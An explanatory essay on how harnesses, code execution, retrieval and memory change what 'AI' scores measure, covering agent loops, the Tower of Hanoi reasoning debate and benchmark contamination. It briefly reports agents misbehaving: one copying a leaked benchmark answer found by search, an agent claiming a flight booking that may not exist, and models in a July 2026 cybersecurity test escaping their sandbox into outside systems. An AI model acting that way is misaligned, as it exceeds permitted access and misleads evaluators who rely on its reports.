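# What AI can do as a system: how code execution, retrieval, self-correction and other components change claims about capability

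## The model, the software around it, and where the line is drawn

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Companies train it on large collections of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code combine such a model with ordinary software, called the harness, that feeds the model information, carries out its requests and keeps its records. The system is the model together with everything else that takes part in a task. When a newspaper reports that "AI" has solved or failed to solve a problem, the result usually comes from a system, and how much credit the model deserves depends on what counts as the AI.

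### What happens in one reply

A model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Software converts the text into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens in the input and the reply.

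The model retains nothing between replies. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, and it can interpret a follow-up question only because software resends the earlier conversation. The model also cannot open a file or start a program. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

### The agent loop

Suppose someone at a small wholesaler asks which orders in a 4,000-row spreadsheet are late. The harness first builds the model's input. In Codex, the input consists of standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's message. At this stage the input includes the spreadsheet's name but none of its contents.

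The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to act. Here the request is to run a few lines of Python that print the column names and the first five rows. The harness runs the code, and the printout shows columns for order number, promised date, delivery date and status. The harness appends the request and the printout to the earlier input and sends the whole text to the model again. The model then writes a program that selects every row whose promised date has passed and whose delivery date is empty. The harness runs the program, gets 37 rows and adds them to the input. On the third pass, the model writes an ordinary message listing those rows. Since the message contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.

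Answering one question took three calls to the model and two runs of a program. The model wrote the code to compare dates, and the Python interpreter ran it on 4,000 rows.

In Anthropic's version, the loop continues as long as the model's replies end in tool calls. It also stops if a reply hits a length limit or the model refuses, so the task may be unfinished when the loop stops. The model's final message is also weak evidence that the task is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

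When an agent sends everything again on each pass, the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of passes. If every pass adds *k* tokens, the *n*-th call carries about *nk* of them, and *n* calls together carry *kn*(*n*+1)/2. Bolin concedes this but points out that each input starts with the exact text of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows only linearly. The context window is a stricter limit. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and when the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step engineers call compaction. The model no longer receives anything the stand-in leaves out, even if it is still in a log on disk.

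### The harness, in words and in symbols

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from armour and horse tack to the test harness of software engineering. It then sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot read or edit the spreadsheet. Without context management, the record grows until the useful parts are hard to find, and without a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported in its last message.

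"Harness" is commonly used more loosely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses it for everything except the model, following a formula that became popular early in 2026: agent = model + harness. The looser sense is better for interpreting test scores, because even a crude wrapper with no controls affects the result. Older texts use the term "scaffolding", which AISafety.info defines as code around a language model that adds to its capabilities, typically without changing its internals. An "evaluation harness" is different software, which assigns test tasks and grades the results.

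Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the loop into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, meaning the record so far plus any stored notes. From it the harness builds an input, $c(s_t)$. The model, with its weights $\theta$, is a policy $\pi_\theta$: a rule that gives every possible output a probability. Its output, the action $a_t$, is a draw from that policy:

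$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

The harness carries out the action, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the harness updates the state by its own rule, $C_H$:

$$s_{t+1} = C_H(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

In the spreadsheet example, $c(s_0)$ contains the question and the file's name, $a_0$ is the request to print five rows, and $o_0$ is the printout. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single reply as the limiting case of an agent, in which the same process runs only once and takes no outside action.

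The model receives only $c(s_t)$, not $s_t$ itself. If the harness had left the printout out of the second input, the model would have had to guess the column names, and a wrong guess would have looked like a weakness of the model. Zhang and colleagues assign adaptation and recovery from errors to the harness alone, which seems too strong. When a program crashes, the harness has to pass back the error message, but $\pi_\theta$ has to use it to write a better program. Training can also make the weights better suited to particular harnesses. Anthropic has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's own tool definitions for jobs such as running shell commands and editing files, and it finds that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

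$B(M,H)$ denotes the score of model $M$ under harness $H$ on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The score is often pass@1, the share of tasks the system solves on a single attempt. A leaderboard that lists one score beside a model's name is reporting $B(M,H)$ for a particular $H$, which it may not disclose. The choice of harness can change the score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on a set of puzzle games is 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

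### Five places to draw the line

The system boundary separates what counts as the system from its surroundings or helpers. Five positions for this boundary, from narrow to wide, cover most claims about AI.

| Boundary | What counts as the system | The late-orders task |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | The trained network, one input and one output | The user pastes the rows into the question and the model answers straight away |
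| Served model | The model as its provider's API (the interface for other programs) delivers it, with hidden reasoning | The same pasted rows, but the model writes private working before it answers |
| Model with general tools | The served model plus a general-purpose harness, whose author built it without knowledge of the task | The loop with the two Python programs |
| Model with a task-specific harness | The model plus software whose author put knowledge of the task into it | The harness supplies the firm's definition of "late" and checks each listed order against it |
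| Whole deployment | All of the above plus people, equipment and working arrangements | A clerk reviews the list, and scanners in the warehouse supply the delivery dates |

The neighbouring rows overlap. Hidden reasoning is more tokens to the network, and could be counted as part of the single reply. It gets its own boundary because other software determines whether it is kept between calls. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's models produce private reasoning messages before they reply or call a tool, and a harness can keep these or discard them after every action. Codex passes them back in encrypted form. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs puzzle tests for AI, gives models its two older tests as plain input and output, with no agent harness. Even there, a model that reasons privately before it answers is a served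 model, and its score does not show what the network can do in one go.

Tools cause the same problem. In the spreadsheet example, the harness ran the programs on the user's side, but for web search and code execution Anthropic can run the loop on its own servers, where one request may trigger several searches or calculations. The customer may see what looks like a single reply, so knowing that someone tested a model "through the API" isn't enough to tell whether it had tools. ARC Prize deals with this by keeping tools off unless the published configuration declares them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system, including built-in tools, because providers often do not disclose the components and the components may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a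 model then rises when someone builds a better harness, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator, and that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search.

The difference between general tools and a task-specific harness is what the harness's author knew about the task. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings open to all API users. This rule works well for clear cases, but in daily use a general-purpose harness can gradually become task-specific as its user adds notes. Codex, for example, adds the user's written instructions to the input. If those instructions say that the wholesaler allows two days' grace, the software already contains some of the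 user's knowledge of the task.

The whole deployment also includes the people. If the clerk strikes two cancelled orders off the list of 37 and phones the courier about another, the firm ends up with a correct list even though the loop made mistakes. Burnell and colleagues insist that no test of separate abilities can replace an end-to-end test of the actual workflow, and they are plainly right for the firm's purposes. But in such a test, the clerk's work counts towards the "AI" system's performance unless someone records how often the clerk stepped in.

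### Compound systems, then and now

Researchers argued for judging whole systems before most of these terms were in use. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post for the Berkeley AI research blog, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound AI system as one that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (which search stored documents) or external tools. In their hypothetical example, the best model of the day solves 30% of coding-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while generating many programs with the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%.

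Those numbers are illustrative, though the post cites AlphaCode as a real system of this kind. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being correct, five attempts would include a correct program with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Independence is a generous assumption, because real attempts tend to fail together on the same hard problems. Something also still has to pick out the program that works.

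The post also gives an early example of an argument over $B(M,H)$. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, each with five worked examples in the prompt. Gemini scored 90.04% when software sampled 32 reasoned answers from it and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. Gemini therefore beat GPT-4 only if the 32 samples counted as part of Gemini.

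In 2024 Zaharia and colleagues still had to argue that such systems were a trend. Their colleagues at Databricks, a data company, had found that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps. By late 2026 such systems are the normal product. Developers can switch on web search and code execution in Anthropic's API, and OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in both ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic reports that coding, research, computer-use and conversational agents all run at scale. Control over the order of steps has also shifted toward the model. Zaharia and colleagues left open whether a programmer's code or the model should direct the work, but in the agent loop the model's output determines the next step on every pass. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe engineering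 effort as moving from prompts to workflows to harnesses, and now partly into training, as developers teach models to plan and use tools.

The bare model is now a special case, so readers need to know which components a claim about "AI" covers before they can weigh the evidence for it. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) calls for benchmark reports that separate model-level from system-level claims and list the tools, memory, prompts and permissions behind a score. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied one statistical method to 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the results rank what was tested. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. The same scores can therefore be strong evidence about a product but very weak evidence about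 the model inside it.

The claim "AI can find the late orders" is true of the loop with its two Python programs, but it may well be false of a single reply to 4,000 pasted rows. The wholesaler who makes the claim is probably counting the clerk as part of the system too. Whether the claim is true depends on which of the five boundaries it refers to.

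## Running code: what an interpreter adds and what it leaves to the model

In the late-orders task, the model wrote two short programs and a Python interpreter applied them to the spreadsheet. An interpreter can carry out the steps of any calculation that can be written as a program, but the model still has to work out what those steps should be.

### From program text to result

The harness runs the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on files, running time and network access, so that a faulty program can do little damage. If a program crashes, the model gets an error message instead of a printout, usually with the location of the faulty line. Suppose one delivery date in the spreadsheet is "n/a". The program stops at that row because Python cannot read "n/a" as a date. The model gets this error and writes a new program that treats such orders as undelivered.

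Running code helps most when a task has many exact steps and each depends on the one before. Suppose the wholesaler wants to know the stock of one product after 4,000 deliveries and sales. The opening stock is 120 boxes and the first three entries are −35, +60 and −18, so the running totals are 85, 145 and 127. A model working in text writes each total and uses it to calculate the next. If it writes 137 instead of 127, every later total is ten boxes too high.

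If each line has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that all 4,000 are right is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. At 99.99% per line it is 67%. To get all 4,000 right 99% of the time, the model could make only about one error per 400,000 lines. In Python the task is a loop of two or three lines of code, which would be no longer for four million entries, and the processor's error rate is negligible.

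### What a transformer can compute

Part of this weakness comes from the network's design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but a longer input does not add layers, so the model can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve these problems, using gates that can take a majority vote over many inputs. Tracking five cups while someone swaps pairs of them is almost certainly outside this class, because it belongs there only if two complexity classes that most theorists think are different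 are the same. So for any given transformer, some sequence of swaps is too long to follow in one pass.

Written reasoning changes this, because every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Let $t(n)$ be the number of intermediate tokens the model may write for an input of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can then solve. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

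$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ refers to the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In this model, a small control unit reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. With $t$ written tokens, a transformer can do at least what a Turing machine does in $t$ steps, and at most what one does in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can follow the cups. If the number of tokens may grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The left-hand result holds for an idealised transformer with a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation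 step.

A real model also has a limited context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, so there are problems it can't solve however long it runs. Schuurmans then connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights, to an external memory, a table of named entries, one of which held the next prompt. Simple software fetched that prompt, filled in values from the table, sent it to the model and stored the values the model wrote in reply. With one prompt for each of 15 states, the system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough tape and time. Schuurmans could check every prompt the model had to answer because there were finitely many.

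Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, later did without the table. Their scheme adds each output to the end of one long string and moves the context window along the string one symbol at a time. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine. They call the model "unaided", but something outside the model has to store a string longer than the context window and move the window along it.

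These theorems support weaker claims about AI systems than the word "universal" suggests. Given enough memory, a Python interpreter is a universal computer by itself, so any system that contains one is universal too, however poor its model. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes would be intractable in practice. In Schuurmans's simulation, a 540-billion-parameter network does a full round of work to move the tape by one cell, and one wrong reply spoils the computation.

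The essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* compares the situation to insertion sort, a method that can sort a list of any length but takes time proportional to the square of the length. A sceptic who says it will never sort a million items will be proved wrong, and so will one who says a billion, but at some length the sort takes too long to be practical. None of this theory covers how a model comes up with the right program.

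### The Tower of Hanoi in text

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models had to carry out every step in text. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

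The team explained the rules in the prompt and asked for the complete list of moves, with the disk, starting peg and destination peg for each. The models could not run code. A simulator checked every move but did not require the shortest solution. The team took 25 samples per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

Reasoning models, which write out long private reasoning before they answer, did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven and eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

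*BeyondBench* (2025) contains a typical failure from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With seven disks, its moves were correct through move 22. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and it continued with invalid moves until it declared the puzzle solved at move 63, about half the minimum number of moves required.

### What caused the collapse

Many critics blamed the failures on the length of the answers. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, took the study to show that even reasoning models run out of output tokens if a puzzle is big enough. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the token limit cannot explain failures at that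 size.

Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models deliberately cut long answers short. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would only leave the list of moves unfinished. It doesn't explain the illegal moves that Apple's simulator found, at around move 40 with eight disks and typically within the first 100 moves with ten.

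Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. Although no answer was long, the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

Accumulated error is a better explanation. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. In Apple's results, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 99.3% per move. That accuracy would give a success rate of 81% at five disks, 43% at seven and 3% at nine. Because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, a small,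 steady error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

A constant error rate per move fits the results only roughly, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Still, this explanation accounts for why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models' trouble was in carrying out the moves. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, faults the Apple team for neglecting "simple, mundane explanations", and an error rate below 1% per move is one such explanation.

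Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. A boat that holds three can't get more than five pairs across, and Apple had counted the models' answers to these impossible cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases and replied that the models already failed at three pairs, which take 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, in up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

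### The same puzzles with an interpreter

Lawsen also asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, made a more systematic comparison. They ran each puzzle five times on two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, with one reasoning model in each pair. With nine or more disks, all four models failed every run when they answered directly, when they could save notes between several replies, and when they wrote a program in pseudocode and traced its execution themselves. When a Python interpreter ran the program instead, all four succeeded in every run up to 13 disks, the largest size tested.

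Results on the other puzzles depended more on the model. In Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, both reasoning models solved every size in all five runs with Python. The ordinary DeepSeek model succeeded in one run of five and the ordinary Qwen model in two, both with three blocks and with thirteen. A correct program works at any size, so success depended on whether the model had written one. No model with an interpreter solved Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, even with only three of each colour. A short search program solves that case almost instantly, so the fault must lie in what the models wrote. Song and colleagues also report successes on River Crossing with more than five pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make those cases impossible, so these scores are best ignored.

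Apple's claim about execution holds for the models as served, within a single reply. Early-2025 models could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even when they had enough room and knew the algorithm. The broader claim about barriers to reasoning does not follow, because occasional slips would produce much the same collapse.

The collapse on Hanoi disappears when a model has general tools. Song and colleagues found that models that failed at nine disks wrote programs that handled thirteen. At least for Hanoi, this answers Shojaee and colleagues, who had defended their ban on tools by asking how a model that cannot reliably perform sequential steps could be expected to write complex code. They make a stronger point when they say that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise, so a correct program for it is weak evidence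 that a model can devise an algorithm.

Building knowledge of the puzzle into the harness has had mixed results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' staged prompts did not overcome the collapse. But a harness that has models vote on every move has since completed a solution of more than a million moves.

### With and without tools on a 2026 benchmark

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured the gap on a benchmark called PermutationProbe. The task is to put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. These are the scores for some of their twelve models on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps:

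| Model | Reasoning in text | With an exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% |

The twelve models scored 17–42% in text and 76–94% with the solver. The newest, Claude Opus 4.5, is well behind the models on sale in late 2026, so the text scores probably understate what current models can do.

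The tool here was a finished search program, so the models did not have to write one. The harness was specific to the task, and Guo, Wu and Yiu treat the gap as an upper limit on what delegation can add. The systems still failed on 6–24% of puzzles because the models made mistakes formatting or copying information to and from the solver. Smaller models made more of these mistakes.

In one mathematical model of text reasoning, the chance of an error grows with each step. For GPT-4o, the estimated error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of a run without errors therefore stays above 95% for only two steps and falls to 50% at about 22. For the main group of models, it falls to 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps.

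The plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* goes further, stating that training models harder does not fix the problem. This claim is based on fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model, which gained 0.9 percentage points. The model with the longest horizon was o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, which suggests that the right training extends the horizon. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also allows for improvement, since a model with suitable weights could follow such a sequence for much longer.

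### Where running code does not help

Someone has to make a problem precise before an interpreter can help solve it. Willison wrote in July 2025 that a model running tools in a loop can "brute force" any problem suited to this approach. The skill then lies in finding such problems, setting up the sandbox, choosing the tools and defining success. In the late-orders task, Python can compare the dates correctly, but it cannot work out whether the firm allows two days' grace. If the model guesses, the interpreter will apply the guess to every row.

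A wrong program can also run without an error message. If the spreadsheet puts the day before the month and the program reads 03/04 as 4 March, it will list the wrong orders. Khan and colleagues recorded a similar failure when they gave two models Python and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o chose a plausible but flawed strategy, ran it and presented an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a flawed method, but it simulated its plan, found the failure and switched to a method that worked. Without tools, o4-mini had answered that some solvable versions of the puzzle were "logically impossible". In this one comparison on one puzzle, both models had the same interpreter, but only o4-mini used it to check its plan. Systems for ARC puzzles can generate many programs and discard those that fail to reproduce the worked examples, but the wholesaler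 has no worked examples to test against.

Perception is harder to hand over to code. If a model misreads a 13 on a scanned delivery note as an 18, Python will calculate with the wrong number. Code can crop or enlarge the scan, but the model still has to read the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five benchmarks and intervened in their runs to test whether the images returned by tools affected the answers. In many runs the model called a tool but did not use the result, and in others it used the evidence but called the tools in a badly planned order. Average accuracy rose with tools, but most of the gain came from a minority of runs in which the model called them sensibly and used what they returned.

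## Retrieval and memory: knowledge kept outside the model

The wholesaler's rule on late deliveries may be in a contract that is stored on the firm's server and that the model has never received. A harness can find the contract and add the relevant clause to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. The system then has knowledge the model did not learn in training.

### From stored documents to the model's input

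Before anyone asks a question, software splits the firm's documents into passages of a few hundred words. A second neural network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This model is trained so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores each vector with its passage in an index.

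When the user asks "Which orders count as late?", the embedding model turns the question into a vector $q$ as well. The software compares $q$ with the vector $d$ of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

A cosine similarity near 1 means that the vectors for the query and the passage point in almost the same direction. The software takes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, and inserts their text into the model's input. The model then answers as if the user had pasted them in.

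The contract might say that goods arriving within two working days of the agreed date are punctual. That sentence shares few words with the question, so a keyword search could easily miss it, but comparing vectors has a good chance of finding it. Keyword search does better on exact strings such as product codes, and many systems use both methods.

In an agent loop, the model writes the queries itself. If a contract refers to a separate schedule of delivery terms, the model can search for the schedule next. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides web search into two operations. A search returns links with short extracts, and a visit opens a page and pulls out the relevant text.

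The benefit of retrieval depends on what the model already knows. Wang and colleagues tested an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on medical questions with and without web search. Web search raised its accuracy from 28% to 41% on the difficult MedXpertQA and from 72% to 87% on MedMCQA, but only from 89% to 91% on MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam.

### Missed and misleading documents

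Splitting a contract into passages can separate a clause from the heading that names the customer it applies to, and the search may then miss the clause. Some questions also need more passages than the software gives the model. For example, five passages can't show how many customers complained about packaging last year, but the model may still answer from them.

The search can also return the wrong document. If the firm replaced its contract in January, the old and new versions have nearly identical vectors because their meanings are so similar, and the search may return a clause that is no longer in force.

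*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how search agents handle such failures. It starts from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Without tools, six recent models answered between 20% and 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave the models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score fell from 26% without search to 6% with it, and every model did worse. Some of this drop may reflect caution, since a system that declines to give an unsupported answer scores nothing, although many users would prefer that to a guess.

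When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, which caution does not explain. More than half of their queries started from guesses in their own reasoning rather than from anything they had retrieved.

The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, all the models scored below 2% on these questions. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. A high BrowseComp score therefore partly reflects what the model remembers, even though the benchmark is supposed to test search.

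### When the answers are online

Many benchmarks and their answers are on public websites, so a model with a search tool can look up an answer it was supposed to work out. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked the pages that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved. For about 3% of the 2,500 expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found a copy of the question and answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

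When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on the whole exam by half a percentage point at most. But Hugging Face was probably not the only source. Scores also fell when the team restricted the agents to pages older than the benchmark, which suggests that later pages contained copies or discussions of the questions.

Wang and colleagues found much more leakage on an older test, MedMCQA, where Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved both question and answer for 24% of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% one step later. The 19% figure understates the agent's ability, because the team counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong. The agent's final accuracy was about 95% on the leaked questions and 85% on the others. If the two groups were equally hard,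 the leaks account for only two or three of the 15 percentage points that web search added.

Wang and colleagues also report that scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam were inflated by up to 4%, which seems too high. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where no search result pointed to a likely benchmark site, a gap that matches the reported figure. But Wang and colleagues detected explicit answers for only three questions, which could add two points at most. Leaks may also make little difference when the model already knows the material. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

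Keeping the questions private or writing new ones does not fully solve the problem, because an agent can obtain answers during the test. A programming task, for example, may include the solution in the code's stored history. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore treats this kind of leak as a property of a single run, so evaluators have to check each run by reading the record of searches and opened files. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

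The wholesaler wants a search tool to find ready-made answers. Finding one counts as contamination only when evaluators want to measure something other than search ability, such as medical reasoning.

### Keeping track of a long task

An agent's history eventually becomes too long for the context window, and the harness has to select what the model receives. The simplest method is truncation, which drops the oldest part of the record and keeps recent steps exact. But if the user said at the start that island customers get an extra day, the model loses that rule and has no sign that it existed.

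Compaction preserves the main points, but the summary is written without knowing which details will matter later. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes improving a program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After compaction, the agent would often undo an optimization that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

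Some harnesses also retain the model's private reasoning between calls. Without it, the model receives its past actions but has to reconstruct the plan behind them. OpenAI tripled its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by switching on retained reasoning and compaction. However, retained reasoning fills the context window faster and can carry a mistaken assumption into later calls.

The agent can also write notes to a file that remains after the session ends. Anything the agent did not write down is lost, and the model still has to open the right file at the right time. A note about two days' grace also becomes misleading once the firm changes its rule. If the harness keeps the full log on disk and lets the model search it, nothing is lost, but the agent has the same trouble finding the right passage in the log as it does in contracts.

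### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's input out of the context window. Their harness stores it as a variable in a Python session and at first gives the model only basic information, such as the text's length, its opening and how to access the rest. The model then writes code to inspect, search and split the text. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, and the results stay in Python variables. The harness truncates long printouts so that they do not fill the window.

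Suppose the wholesaler wants to count complaints about packaging in 6,000 emails. A keyword search would miss complaints such as "everything arrived soaked". The main model can instead write a loop that sends 50 emails at a time to a smaller model, with instructions to count the complaints about packaging, and adds up the counts. The loop makes 120 calls, and the emails never enter the main model's context window. If that window holds $K$ tokens and each turn adds $c$ tokens, the main model has at most $K/c$ turns, but a single turn can start thousands of calls.

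*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described programming sessions that start further sessions for subtasks. Zhang and colleagues tested their version on four main benchmarks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in all, and each answer requires several of them. OOLONG requires the system to classify thousands of short entries and count the results, and OOLONG-Pairs to list all pairs of entries that meet a condition. These are the scores with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the recursive system:

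| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| With keyword retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| With compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no inner calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
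| Recursive system, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

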